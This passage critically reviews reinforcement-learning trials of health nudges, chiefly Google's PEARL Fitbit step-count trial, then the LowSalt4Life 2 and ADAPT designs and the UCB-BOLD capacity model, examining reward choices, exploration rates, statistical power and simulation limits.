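DIAMANTE had about 55 people in each arm, too few to measure a gain of a few hundred steps precisely. In 2024, Google ran PEARL, a trial with the same central comparison, learned messages against random ones, among 13,463 users of its Fitbit activity trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, which gives the trial its name.

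The Fitbit app invited a random sample of users through a card on the page that shows their step counts. They had to be aged 22 to 60, live in the United States and report fewer than 8,000 steps a day over the previous month. People joined between February and June 2024, took part for 60 days and received no payment. Software assigned each of them at random to one of four arms:

- The *control* arm (3,304 people) received no messages from the trial.
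- The *random* arm (3,337) received one message a day, with its theme and time drawn at random.
- The *fixed* arm (3,419) also received one a day, but each person's answers to an entry survey weighted the draw.
- The *learning* arm (3,403) received one a day, chosen by the algorithm.

The trial's term for its messages is *nudges*. All four arms kept the Fitbit app's ordinary notifications, including reminders to be active, so the control arm still received prompts.

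### Twelve possible nudges a day

Each nudge had one of six themes: ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, perceived benefit or prioritisation. The themes came from a theory that behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. A nudge could arrive at 6 am or 3 pm, which makes 12 possible actions. Once the theme was chosen, the system picked a message at random from a bank of about 155. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked those written by a language model.

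The reward was the relative change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after the nudge:

$$r = \frac{y - y_0}{y_0}$$

Here *y* is the step count in those 24 hours and *y*₀ is the person's average from the month before the trial, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends. If someone who usually takes 5,000 steps takes 5,500 after a nudge, the reward is 0.10. For someone who usually takes 2,500, the same 500 extra steps would give a reward of 0.20. So the algorithm's shared model gives more weight to people who walk little, while the trial's main outcome counts every step equally.

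The 24-hour reward windows can overlap. If a 3 pm nudge is followed by one at 6 am the next day, the last nine hours of the first window also include any effect of the second nudge.

The algorithm was a contextual bandit that pooled data from everyone in the learning arm. It predicted the reward of each action with XGBoost, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs included age, survey answers, walking before the trial and over the past week, recent nudges and how the person had rated them. Two people could therefore receive different nudges from the same model on the same day.

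Every night the system collected new data and chose the next day's nudge for each person. Once a week the team retrained the model on the data collected so far, holding some back to test it. The retraining used importance weights to correct for how often the earlier policy had sent each nudge. If the old policy had sent a nudge with probability 0.1 and the new one would send it with probability 0.8, the reward from that nudge got a weight of eight.

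### How often did the algorithm choose at random?

After a pilot phase, the team chose epsilon-greedy exploration because it was easy to interpret and compute. The PEARL paper contradicts itself about ε, so readers can't use that one number to tell how much the algorithm experimented on participants, as they should be able to with such a simple method.

The paper defines ε as the probability of picking one of the 12 nudges at random, and sets it at 0.7 or 0.8. But it also says that a lower ε leads to more exploration, which contradicts this definition. Either that remark is a mistake, or the definition is reversed and ε is the probability of following the model's recommendation. The table shows what each reading means for a person over 60 days.

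| | ε is the chance of a random nudge | ε is the chance of the recommended nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a random draw, ε = 0.7 | 42 | 18 |
| Days with a random draw, ε = 0.8 | 48 | 12 |
| Chance of the recommended nudge, ε = 0.7 | 36% | 73% |
| Chance of the recommended nudge, ε = 0.8 | 27% | 82% |

The last two rows include the 1 in 12 random draws that pick the recommended nudge. The algorithm used the more exploratory value, which is 0.8 on the first reading and 0.7 on the second, when the models in its ensemble disagreed about what to send.

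Convention favours the second reading. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses an ε of 0.1 as its example of the standard definition, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes ε as usually close to 0. By that definition, 0.7 or 0.8 would be an unusually high rate of random choice. The reverse definition also appears in this field. In *Unleashing the Potential of Reinforcement Learning for Personalizing Behavioral Transformations*, Weimann and Gißke use ε for the chance of taking the best action.

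The size of the effect also suggests that the second reading is correct. In the first month, the learning arm gained 218 more steps a day than the random arm. If a nudge affects only the day after it, the whole gain must come from days when the algorithm followed its model. On the first reading, those are 20% to 30% of days, so a recommended nudge would have to add about 730 to 1,090 more steps than a random one. On the second reading, it would have to add only 270 to 310, which is more plausible for a one-line notification. But the estimate of 218 is imprecise. If the true gain were 64 steps, the low end of the 95% interval, a recommended nudge would have to add only 210 to 320 steps on the first reading.

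Earlier documents do not resolve the contradiction. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same trial, gives the same two values and the same remark that a lower value means more exploration. Google's public summary of the 2024 protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues), lists message content and timing as targets for personalisation but gives no exploration rate. Outsiders cannot check the code because it is proprietary.

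If the first reading is right, people in the learning arm received mostly random nudges, so the trial tested a heavily diluted version of what the algorithm had learned. Which reading is right also affects any later analysis that uses importance weights. With ε at 0.8, a nudge that the model did not recommend had a 1 in 15 chance of being chosen on the first reading and a 1 in 60 chance on the second, so its weight would be either 15 or 60.

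### Walking increased in every arm

The table shows average daily steps for the 7,711 people in the analysis.

| Arm | Month before the trial | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learning | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

Even the control arm walked 390 more steps a day in the first month. Some of this increase was expected, because the trial selected people after a month of little walking, and some would have returned to a higher usual level anyway. The season may also have contributed, since enrolment ran from winter into early summer. Without a control arm, researchers could easily have credited these steps to the nudges.

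Lee and colleagues compared the arms by how much each person's walking had changed since the month before the trial. They adjusted the p-values of the four primary comparisons for the number of tests.

| Comparison | Month 1, steps a day | Month 2, steps a day | Adjusted p, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning against random | +218 (p = .005) | +147 | .19 |
| Learning against fixed | +238 (p = .002) | +135 | .20 |
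| Random against control | +78 (p = .33) | +63 | .60 |
| Fixed against random | −20 (p = .80) | +12 | .88 |
| Learning against control | +296 (p < .001) | +210 (p = .01) | Not a primary comparison |

The primary comparisons were the first four rows in month 2, and none was statistically significant. The comparison with random nudges, which separates the effect of learning from that of being messaged, had a 95% interval of about −15 to 309 steps. Its unadjusted p-value in the preprint was .076, so it would have missed the usual threshold even without adjustment.

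The only significant difference in month 2 was the learning arm's gain of 210 steps over the control arm. The abstract calls this a prespecified primary analysis, but the methods section does not list it as one. The abstract of the accepted manuscript, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (2026), had reported the same gain without calling it primary. The label matters because the result's p-value was not adjusted for multiple comparisons. If the result had been counted as a fifth primary comparison, the team's own adjustment method would have raised the p-value from .012 to about .06.

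The team had calculated that it needed 1,392 people per arm to detect a difference of 200 steps, and it analysed at least 1,813 per arm. But step counts varied so much that, judging by the published standard errors, the comparison with random nudges had only about a two-thirds chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The month 2 result is therefore compatible with either a useful effect or no effect.

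### Whether the effect really faded

All three estimated advantages of the learning arm were smaller in the second month, but this could be partly chance. In an exploratory model of daily steps, the learning arm's estimated lead over the control arm was 208 steps, declining by 0.6 steps a day. The 95% interval for that trend runs from a decline of 3.4 steps a day to an increase of 2.2, so by day 60 the lead could have nearly disappeared or grown.

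The 208 steps are the fitted lead at the start of the trial, not the average over two months, because the model has a separate term for change over time. By day 60 the fitted lead is about 170. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite the 208 steps as evidence of a sustained effect.

If the gain came from learning during each person's 60 days, we would not expect an early lead. The algorithm may have had a useful model from the pilot phase, and people who joined late may have benefited from what it had learned from others. That benefit should have made later participants gain more than earlier ones, but the team found that enrolment month had no significant effect on the primary outcome. This is only weak evidence against learning, because the weather was changing at the same time.

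In the learning arm, the algorithm favoured nudges about perceived benefit and planning for the first week or so and then moved to ability. Overall it sent 10% more ability nudges and 7% more afternoon nudges than the random arm received. If these figures are percentage points, the shift is too small to explain the month 1 gain by itself, because each change of theme or time would have had to add nearly 1,300 steps. Most of the gain would then have to come from better matching of nudges to people and days, or from chance.

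The paper has little direct evidence of such matching. It reports that the model relied most on previous walking, weight and age, but a feature can help predict the reward without showing which nudge suits whom. Previous walking is bound to matter because it is the denominator of the reward. A resampling test like the one for HeartSteps would be more informative, and with nearly 2,000 people it would have far more data than the HeartSteps test did.

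### Why survey-based nudges did no better than random ones

The fixed arm tested a common idea in health psychology, which is to ask people what stops them from exercising and send messages about that. Tailoring messages to a survey clearly outperformed random messages in the 2014 simulation by Piette's team, but it made no detectable difference in PEARL.

In the fixed arm, the survey gave each theme a score from 1 to 5, with a low score indicating a barrier. The software subtracted each score from 5 and picked the day's theme at random, with probabilities proportional to the results. For example, someone who scored 2 on planning and 4 on the other five themes would have a weight of 3 for planning and 1 for each of the others, and so would receive planning nudges on 37.5% of days and each other theme on 12.5%. Someone with equal scores would receive the same mix as the random arm. For the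 time of day, the software used the person's stated preference 70% of the time.

Lee and colleagues conclude that rules fixed at the start cannot keep up with barriers that change from day to day. This may be true, but the trial did not vary how often the rules were updated, and two other explanations fit the results.

The fixed arm's nudges were still largely random, so there was little difference from the random arm to detect. The 95% interval for the fixed arm's advantage in month 2 runs from about −150 to 170 steps. A stricter rule that always addressed the largest barrier would have been a better test.

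The other is that the messages did not remove the barriers they addressed. The fixed arm sent many nudges about physical opportunity, the theme that participants rated worst. Participants commented that these nudges assumed they had pavements or stairs nearby. Someone who reports having nowhere to walk would receive more messages suggesting places to walk, and asking that person again every week would not help.

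### How much confidence the numbers deserve

The analysis covers 57% of the people enrolled, although both versions of the paper give the figure as 68%. Of the 5,752 people left out, 1,522 had withdrawn and 1,511 had too little data (fewer than seven days with at least 500 steps in one of the months). Most of the others had presumably walked more than 8,000 steps a day before the trial, contrary to what they had reported. Excluding people for their earlier walking does not bias the comparison between arms, because the arm they were assigned to cannot have affected how much they walked before the trial.

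Exclusions based on what happened during the trial are more of a problem. The analysis kept 55% of the control arm and 59% of the learning arm, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The learning arm's advantage would look too small if the people who stayed in the control arm were unusually keen, and too large if they were unusually inactive. The random arm kept 57%, so the comparison between learned and random nudges is less vulnerable to this bias. The team also ran an analysis that filled in missing data, but the main text does not give its results.

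Pooling also makes the p-values too small, because one person's response influences the nudges that others receive. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this for their model of daily steps, but it applies to every comparison involving the learning arm. By the formula in the section on Oralytics, a correlation of 0.001 between the nearly 2,000 people in the learning arm would triple the variance of that arm's average. The p-value for the learning arm's month 1 advantage over random nudges would rise from .005 to about .05. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual correlation, which could be smaller.

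The team registered PEARL with ClinicalTrials.gov after the trial ended. Tundra Space's *Evaluating PEARL*, a copy of the record, dates the trial's start to February 2024 and the record's latest update to 25 August 2026, the day the journal accepted the paper. The preprint refers to an earlier registration on OSF, a public repository for study plans, and Google dates that protocol to 2024. The team seems likely to have chosen its primary comparisons before seeing the data, since a team choosing afterwards would be unlikely to pick four that all failed, but the year alone does not confirm this.

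Nobody outside Google has verified the results. The data are not public. Two researchers reviewed the code and reproduced the main findings, but both worked for Google at the time and are among the paper's authors.

The participants were also not typical of inactive adults. Women made up 86% of those analysed, and the average age was 42. All of them owned a Fitbit and had volunteered for a study about walking. They were not paid, which makes the trial more like ordinary app use than DIAMANTE was.

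### The case for scale

PEARL's strongest evidence is for feasibility. One system chose a nudge every day for thousands of people and updated its model every week, and study staff didn't have to phone anyone to keep the data coming. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists PEARL among recent trials in which reinforcement learning has shown promise, which fairly describes the month 1 results.

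The data do not support Lee and colleagues' further claim that the benefit does not weaken when such algorithms move from small academic trials to mass use. The advantage over random messages was 218 steps in month 1 and 147 in month 2, compared with an average of about 270 in DIAMANTE. The trials differ too much in length and participants for a direct comparison, and DIAMANTE's estimate was probably too high.

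The PEARL researchers also argue that 200 to 300 extra steps a day, or two to three minutes of walking at an ordinary pace, could matter across a large population. Sending another notification costs almost nothing, so even a small gain could be worthwhile if it lasted. But the studies they cite for health benefits link step counts to disease and death without assigning people to walk more, and PEARL followed its participants for only two months.

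### A message every day, wanted or not

All 12 actions involved sending a nudge. Everyone in the three nudge arms was due to receive 60 nudges in 60 days, and the algorithm could change only the theme and time of each. If it had learned that a person walked less after every kind of nudge, it could only have chosen the least harmful one. HeartSteps V2, by contrast, could cut its suggestions to a tenth of decision times.

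Participants could dismiss a nudge or turn off notifications in the app's settings, though the paper does not report how many did. The published list of the algorithm's inputs does not include the time of day that people said they preferred, so the algorithm would have had to infer from steps or ratings that someone disliked 6 am messages.

Withdrawal rates are weak evidence of how burdensome the nudges were. Withdrawal was highest in the control arm, at 13.5%, compared with 10.6% across the three nudge arms. People had joined a study of messages, and those who received none probably realised which arm they were in and lost interest. Daily nudges evidently did not make large numbers of people withdraw, but the trial had no arm with less frequent nudges to test whether more people would have stayed.

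Participants could also rate each nudge with a thumbs up or down, and 5,514 people rated 92,945 nudges, about 17 each. Ratings were favourable for 90% of nudges about ability, 88% of those about perceived benefit, 83% of those about social opportunity and 79% of those about physical opportunity. These figures probably overstate how much participants liked the nudges, because people who found them tiresome may have ignored them. Favourable ratings also did not mean that people acted on the nudges, since random nudges had no detectable effect on walking.

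An exit survey asked participants whether they would recommend nudges to friends or family starting to exercise, and how they rated the nudges' customisation and relevance.

| Arm | Answered the survey | Would recommend nudges | Rated customisation favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18% | 49% | 11% |
| Random | 30% | 74% | 27% |
| Fixed | 31% | 71% | 24% |
| Learning | 31% | 78% | 37% |

The response rates are shares of the people analysed. According to the preprint, 2,151 people (28%) answered overall. The journal version gives 2,985, but its counts for the four arms add up to 2,151.

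The learning arm's small lead over the random arm in recommendations could easily be chance, but its 10-point lead on customisation probably isn't. People in the learning arm seemed to find their nudges more relevant, though perhaps only because they received more nudges on the popular ability theme. The control arm's answers also show that such surveys can be unreliable, since 11% of its respondents praised the customisation of nudges they had never received.

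### A reward that ended after 24 hours

Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in month 2 to the reward, which measured steps over the next 24 hours and did not account for whether people kept using the app or formed a habit. They recommend that future versions balance immediate steps against long-term engagement, and add that the algorithm may also need more information about its users.

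This explanation is plausible but untested, because the trial did not compare two rewards. The effect could also have faded because people got used to the messages, because an initial novelty effect wore off, or by chance. Messages did not repeat very often. If the draws allowed repeats, someone in the random arm would have seen about 50 different ones in 60 days. But they were all brief texts urging the person to walk, so people could have tired of that kind of message.

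Changing the reward alone would not be enough. If daily interruptions wore people out, an algorithm rewarded for retention would still need the option of skipping a day. It would also need to link a decision to consequences that appear weeks later, after dozens of other nudges, which a bandit cannot do.

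## Two designs for slower outcomes: sodium intake and lasting physical activity

PEARL's algorithm learned from the steps people took within 24 hours, although its designers wanted lasting change. The mismatch is larger when a team wants to lower someone's salt intake over months or keep them active for most of a year, because the outcome is then observed too rarely for the algorithm to learn much from it.

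Suppose an app tosses a coin 12 times a week for 35 weeks to decide whether to send a suggestion, and once a week the person rates how they feel about exercise on a seven-point scale. The weekly number of suggestions has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the weekly score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points from other causes, the standard error of the effect of one suggestion is 0.5/(1.7 × √35), or about 0.05 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, one suggestion would have to move the weekly score by about 0.14 points. At that rate, 12 suggestions would move it by more than 1.5 points, which few reminders could do.

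A team can replace the slow outcome with a quick one that should change with it, as in LowSalt4Life 2. Or it can keep the slow outcome and make assumptions about the steps that lead to it, as in ADAPT, a trial for heart patients.

### LowSalt4Life 2: opening an app instead of eating less salt

People in the United States get most of their sodium from processed food and restaurant meals. The LowSalt4Life 2 app therefore uses the phone's location to detect when someone arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant, and each arrival is a decision time. For the first two months, the app sends a notification at 80% of arrivals to encourage the person to look up low-salt options.

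Gonzalez and colleagues considered asking people what they had chosen to eat, but decided that the questions would be too burdensome, many answers would be missing, and the rest might be inaccurate. Laboratory measures of sodium could not show the effect of a single notification. The team therefore based the reward on whether someone opened the app within 30 minutes of arrival. Tapping on a notification opens the app, so a notification can raise this reward whatever the person then buys. Once people chose low-salt food without opening the app, the algorithm might send too few notifications. The team accepted this risk, partly because people would be tiring of notifications by then.

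The algorithm is a Thompson sampling bandit. It uses the time of day and week, the weather, the type of situation the phone recorded, and whether the person opened the app in the past week. A logistic regression predicts the chance that the person will open the app with and without a notification.

At two to four arrivals a week, each person contributes about 16 to 32 decisions before the first update, and only three to six of those are decisions not to send a notification. If someone opens the app at 30% of arrivals, the standard error of a notification's estimated effect for that person would be about 23 percentage points after 24 decisions. The algorithm therefore relies on partial pooling, as MiWaves does.

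### Computing cost, missing data and a cap of 0.95

Fitting this model takes so much computation that the team rejected monthly updates. The software instead updates each person's policy only twice, two and four months after they join. Someone who tires of notifications early in the third month could wait nearly two months for the algorithm to adjust. The model does allow people's responses to change after each update, and participants who join late benefit from data from earlier participants' later months.

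The team also had to limit the number of coefficients. With five yes-or-no features, a model without interactions needs six coefficients, one for each feature and one for the notification. Adding every pair of features, and letting each feature and pair change the notification's effect, brings the total to 31. (The paper gives 50 because it counts each pair twice.) The team's software adds an interaction only if the data contain enough variation to estimate it, and limits the total number. The starting distributions also pull interactions towards zero more strongly than single features. Without this pull, a person who had opened the app on every weekend visit could make the regression fail, because no finite coefficient would fit the data best.

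Gonzalez and colleagues compared this compromise with a simpler and a more complicated model in simulated trials. The simple model did best when context did not change the effect of notifications. When context mattered a lot, the compromise did about as well as the complicated model, and the simple one did much worse. The complicated model took more than 14 days per simulation, so the team ran it on only five simulated datasets in each setting, compared with 50 for the others. In the setting where context mattered, notifications became less effective over time but never did harm, so the comparison does not show how the algorithm would treat someone whom notifications discouraged.

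The app always records whether it sent a notification and whether the person opened the app, but it may lack some of the context. The model treats a missing value as a separate category, "unknown". If that category has never occurred in the data, the software averages the sending probabilities for the known categories. A trial that starts in summer has no data on cold days at first, so the software can use its estimate for cool days until it has data on cold ones.

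The probability of sending a notification cannot exceed 0.95, compared with 0.8 in HeartSteps V2. Someone at this cap with three arrivals a week would have one without a notification about every seven weeks, which leaves very little data on whether the person still needs reminding.

The team also checked whether the app sent notifications as often as the algorithm intended. It grouped decisions by their intended probability of a notification, in steps of 0.05, and compared that probability with the share of decisions in each group that led to one. The two differed significantly in three groups, which the team considered acceptable. In separate checks, the team found that software updates had caused a data-collection fault, and fixed it within days.

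The November 2025 paper contains no sodium results, and the trial was not yet complete when the team wrote it. The simulations and checks show that the software can run, but they do not show that opening the app leads people to eat less salt.

### ADAPT: learning from how people feel about activity

The ADAPT team keeps the slow outcome as the algorithm's target. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm, which will send suggestions to about half of the trial's 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for 36 weeks. The team planned to start the trial in autumn 2026.

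The algorithm will decide twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest physical activity. Its target is the person's average answer to 12 weekly questions about how being active feels, each scored from 1 to 7. The team chose this target because people who enjoy activity tend to stay active, whereas prompts may raise activity only briefly.

To connect 12 decisions with one weekly score, the researchers drew a *causal diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back. The diagram contains two routes from a suggestion to later feelings:

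- **Benefit:** A suggestion leads to more steps in the next four hours and makes the person expect to enjoy their next activity more. Both improve the next weekly score.
- **Burden:** A suggestion makes the person less likely to open the app, wear the Fitbit or complete the daily check-in. The app then seems less useful the following week, which reduces that week's steps and expected enjoyment, and so lowers the score a week later.

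The second route takes a week longer than the first, so an algorithm that looked only at the next score would miss the burden.

### How one suggestion can raise activity today and lower it later

The app estimates how useful the person finds it from a formula fitted to an earlier ADAPT trial:

$$\hat{e}_w = 0.915 + 0.119\,\hat{e}_{w-1} + 0.318\,V + 0.232\,F + 0.905\,D$$

Here *V* is the previous week's average for app page views, *F* the share of days on which the person wore the Fitbit, and *D* the share of daily check-ins they completed. The formula could also have used people's own weekly ratings of the app, but the fitted weight on those ratings was zero, so the quantity labelled "perceived usefulness" measures daily engagement.

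Suppose a suggestion on Tuesday afternoon adds 300 steps, but the person finds it annoying and skips Wednesday's check-in. Missing one of six check-ins lowers next week's estimate of usefulness by 0.905/6, or 0.15. If each unit of usefulness adds 200 steps after every decision time (an invented figure), the person walks 12 × 0.15 × 200, or about 360, fewer steps over the next week's 12 decision times. About 12% of each week's fall carries over into the next, for a total loss of about 410 steps. An algorithm rewarded for steps over four hours would count the suggestion as a gain of 300, although the person would walk about 110 fewer steps overall.

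The answer depends on how often suggestions lead to a missed check-in. If only half of them did, the expected loss would be about 205 steps, and sending them would be worthwhile. The example leaves out changes in how the person feels about activity, which could add to both the gain and the loss.

### What the diagram contributes to the algorithm

The diagram first helps to shorten the *state*. In the diagram, the past influences later weeks only through how the person feels about activity and how useful they find the app. The algorithm can therefore replace months of records with estimates of these two quantities, averages of this week's data, such as steps and check-ins, and a few facts about the current situation, such as how many suggestions the person has recently received.

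The second use is to fill gaps in the data. Each week, the app randomly asks either all 12 questions or only three, and people sometimes don't respond. In the earlier trial, the 28 people whose data the team used completed about 71% of their weekly surveys. At that rate, the algorithm would receive about 25 surveys per person in 36 weeks, only half of them full. For weeks without a full survey, it keeps a large set of possible scores and gives more weight to those that fit any short-survey answers, the person's steps and their expected enjoyment. The state includes the average of this set and its spread, which measures how uncertain the score is.

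The diagram also helps to share out credit. In the basic version, the weekly score is a reward for Saturday afternoon's decision alone, and the algorithm passes its value back to earlier decisions over successive updates. The team tried adding the change in perceived usefulness to the weekly reward:

$$R_{w+1} = \hat{b}_{w+1} + \gamma\,\hat{e}_{w+1} - \hat{e}_w$$

*b̂* is the estimated feelings score. If γ is 0.9 and usefulness stays at 2.0, the added terms total −0.2. If usefulness falls to 1.8, they total −0.38, so the algorithm registers the burden a week before it affects feelings. Over an infinite series of weeks, the added terms cancel except for a constant set by the starting value, so in theory they do not change which policy is best.

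The algorithm also divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, a method called *reward redistribution*. It estimates how much each suggestion changed subsequent step counts, check-ins and expected enjoyment, and bases each decision's share on these estimates. For instance, if morning suggestions lead to more walking than afternoon ones, they can receive more of the credit for a good week.

Each person's policy starts with information from the earlier trial and then learns only from that person's data. The value estimates have 27 coefficients, which is a lot for 36 weekly scores. In the first week, the algorithm sends suggestions with probability 0.5. To explore after that, it keeps many slightly different versions of the value estimates and sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the share of versions that favour it, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who is always available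 can therefore expect between about 48 and 384 suggestions over the whole trial.

### Most designs did no better than a coin toss

Liu and colleagues tested five versions on simulated people. They started with 43 participants who had completed 12 weeks of the earlier trial, then excluded eight with too little data and seven whose scores were already very high. They built a model of each of the remaining 28 and ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people drawn from those models.

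They also varied how much a good policy could improve on never sending prompts. A strong reference policy raised the total score by 0.275, 0.479 or 0.813 standard deviations of a simulated person's own variation. The middle value came from the fitted data.

| Version | Result in the simulated trials |
|---|---|
| Basic version, γ = 0.9 | No detectable advantage over sending at random half the time |
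| Basic version, γ = 0.5 | Worse than with γ = 0.9 |
| Separate value for each week's starting state | No better than the basic version, and slightly worse when effects were weak |
| Usefulness added to the reward | No detectable advantage over random sending |
| Usefulness added and reward redistributed | Better than random sending, by a small margin except when effects were strong |

The team chose the last version for the trial. In the simulation, it had a clear advantage when the researchers strengthened the benefit route, which works through quick changes such as steps in the next four hours. Its weakest result was a small advantage when they strengthened the burden route instead, so the simulation supports the design most strongly where delayed harm matters least.

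The simulated people resemble the real ones in many respects. On average, between 90% and 98% of the real measurements fell within the simulator's 95% ranges. But the team had fitted the simulator to the same measurements, so this is not an independent test. The simulator also extrapolates from 12 weeks of behaviour to 36. No real person has used the algorithm yet.

### What would mislead the algorithm if the diagram were wrong

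The simulator can't test the diagram because the researchers built the simulator from it. For example, they started by assuming that suggestions were slightly likely to reduce engagement and that engagement was slightly likely to increase walking. Their starting assumptions also affected how the model divided the credit for a change in feelings between steps and expected enjoyment. The weekly averages of steps and expected enjoyment had a correlation of about 0.9 in the data, too high to separate their effects reliably.

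A wrong arrow could distort the algorithm's estimates when a survey is missing. The algorithm assumes that whether someone skips the weekly survey depends on how useful they find the app, and that skipping it gives no further information about how they feel about activity. But a cardiac patient might skip it because a walk left them breathless and discouraged. The algorithm would not treat the missing survey as a bad sign, so its estimate of the patient's feelings about activity could stay too high.

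Success can also look like burden in the data. A person who has formed a walking habit may open the app less, which would lower the estimated usefulness. The algorithm could then predict worse weeks ahead even though the person is doing well.

The diagram could also leave out a route. Suppose suggestions make people walk more but turn walking into a chore, and the daily question about expected enjoyment does not detect this. Reward redistribution would credit the suggestions for the extra steps. The weekly scores would eventually contradict this, but one person's scores are slow to reveal a suggestion's effect, as the calculation at the start of this section shows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the diagram and call for tests of how it performs when the diagram's structure is wrong.

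### When following advice changes whether people follow it again

A simpler model of delayed effects comes from Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*. It describes a person's capacity to follow recommendations with a single number, *x*, which changes from day to day:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + c\,d_t + w_t, \qquad \Pr(d_t = 1 \mid u_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_t+\mu)}}$$

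This version covers one type of recommendation. The variable *u* is 1 when the app makes a recommendation, and *d* is 1 when the person follows it. The coefficient *a* describes how much of the current capacity persists, *b* is the effect of receiving the recommendation, and *c* is the effect of following it. The constant μ sets how easy the recommendation is to follow, and *w* is noise.

Because *b* and *c* are separate, the same daily prompt could strengthen one person's habit and lead another to disengage. Suppose a recommendation lowers capacity by 0.4 and following it adds 0.6. The recommendation then raises capacity on average only if the person follows it more than two-thirds of the time. With μ at 0, someone with a capacity of 1 follows it 73% of the time and gains 0.04 on average. Someone with a capacity of −1 follows it 27% of the time and loses 0.24 on average.

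The researchers' algorithm, UCB-BOLD, learns these coefficients and plans ahead, with a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain. Their main result is that its total regret over *T* decisions grows no faster than about √*T*, so the upper bound on average regret per decision halves when the number of decisions quadruples. The bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, which makes it much weaker when the algorithm looks further ahead. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by eight, although the researchers suspect that a tighter bound is possible.

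This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The app must observe the person's capacity without gaps, for instance through daily questions, and know the value of each type of recommendation in advance. The coefficients must also stay constant. ADAPT's designers could not assume complete observations, so they needed methods for handling hidden quantities.

To test their method, Pulick and colleagues fitted their model to data from 16 people who had been prompted for up to four weeks to stand or move at work. They used the fitted model to generate 100 synthetic patients and simulated two years of daily recommendations. They also added a motivating message that carried no direct reward but could raise capacity for later days. The table gives average regret among the patients each method served worst, where a perfect policy scores 0 and random choice scores about 1.

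| Method | Worst-served half | Worst-served 5% |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Better of two look-ahead methods without a model of capacity | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Bandit | 0.40 | 0.87 |

In some settings, one action was nearly always best for up to about half the patients, so a bandit or even a fixed recommendation was good enough for them. Planning helped the other patients much more. But the synthetic patients followed the same equations that UCB-BOLD assumes, and the researchers did not test those equations against alternatives. The original prompts were hourly, and nobody knows whether capacity would behave the same way from day to day.

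### Fast learning or foresight

The LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm is a bandit, so it can learn from less data than a method that accounts for delayed effects, but it ignores delayed harm. Gonzalez and colleagues expect most delayed effects in such trials to come from habituation and burden. They suggest penalizing the algorithm for each message, much as the HeartSteps threshold does, or rewarding an intermediate outcome closer to the behaviour. Either change would keep learning manageable, but the designers would have to choose the penalty or intermediate outcome well.

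A look-ahead method can in principle learn the delayed harm of prompting from the data, but one person rarely supplies enough. In Pulick and colleagues' simulations, the methods without a model of capacity fell further behind over 180 days than over two years. Designers can make up for the missing data with assumptions, such as a single number for capacity or a diagram with two routes. These leave the algorithm far less to learn, but the quality of its planning then depends on how accurate the assumptions are.

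These simulations don't show how much ADAPT benefits from looking beyond the current week, because all five versions did so and the researchers did not include a bandit that learned from steps over four hours. The trial won't make that comparison either. It randomises people to have the ADAPT programme or not, and separately to a programme on motivation, but no arm receives ADAPT with suggestions sent at random throughout. If people with ADAPT feel better about activity after 36 weeks, the suggestions or another part of the programme could be responsible, even if the algorithm learned nothing useful.
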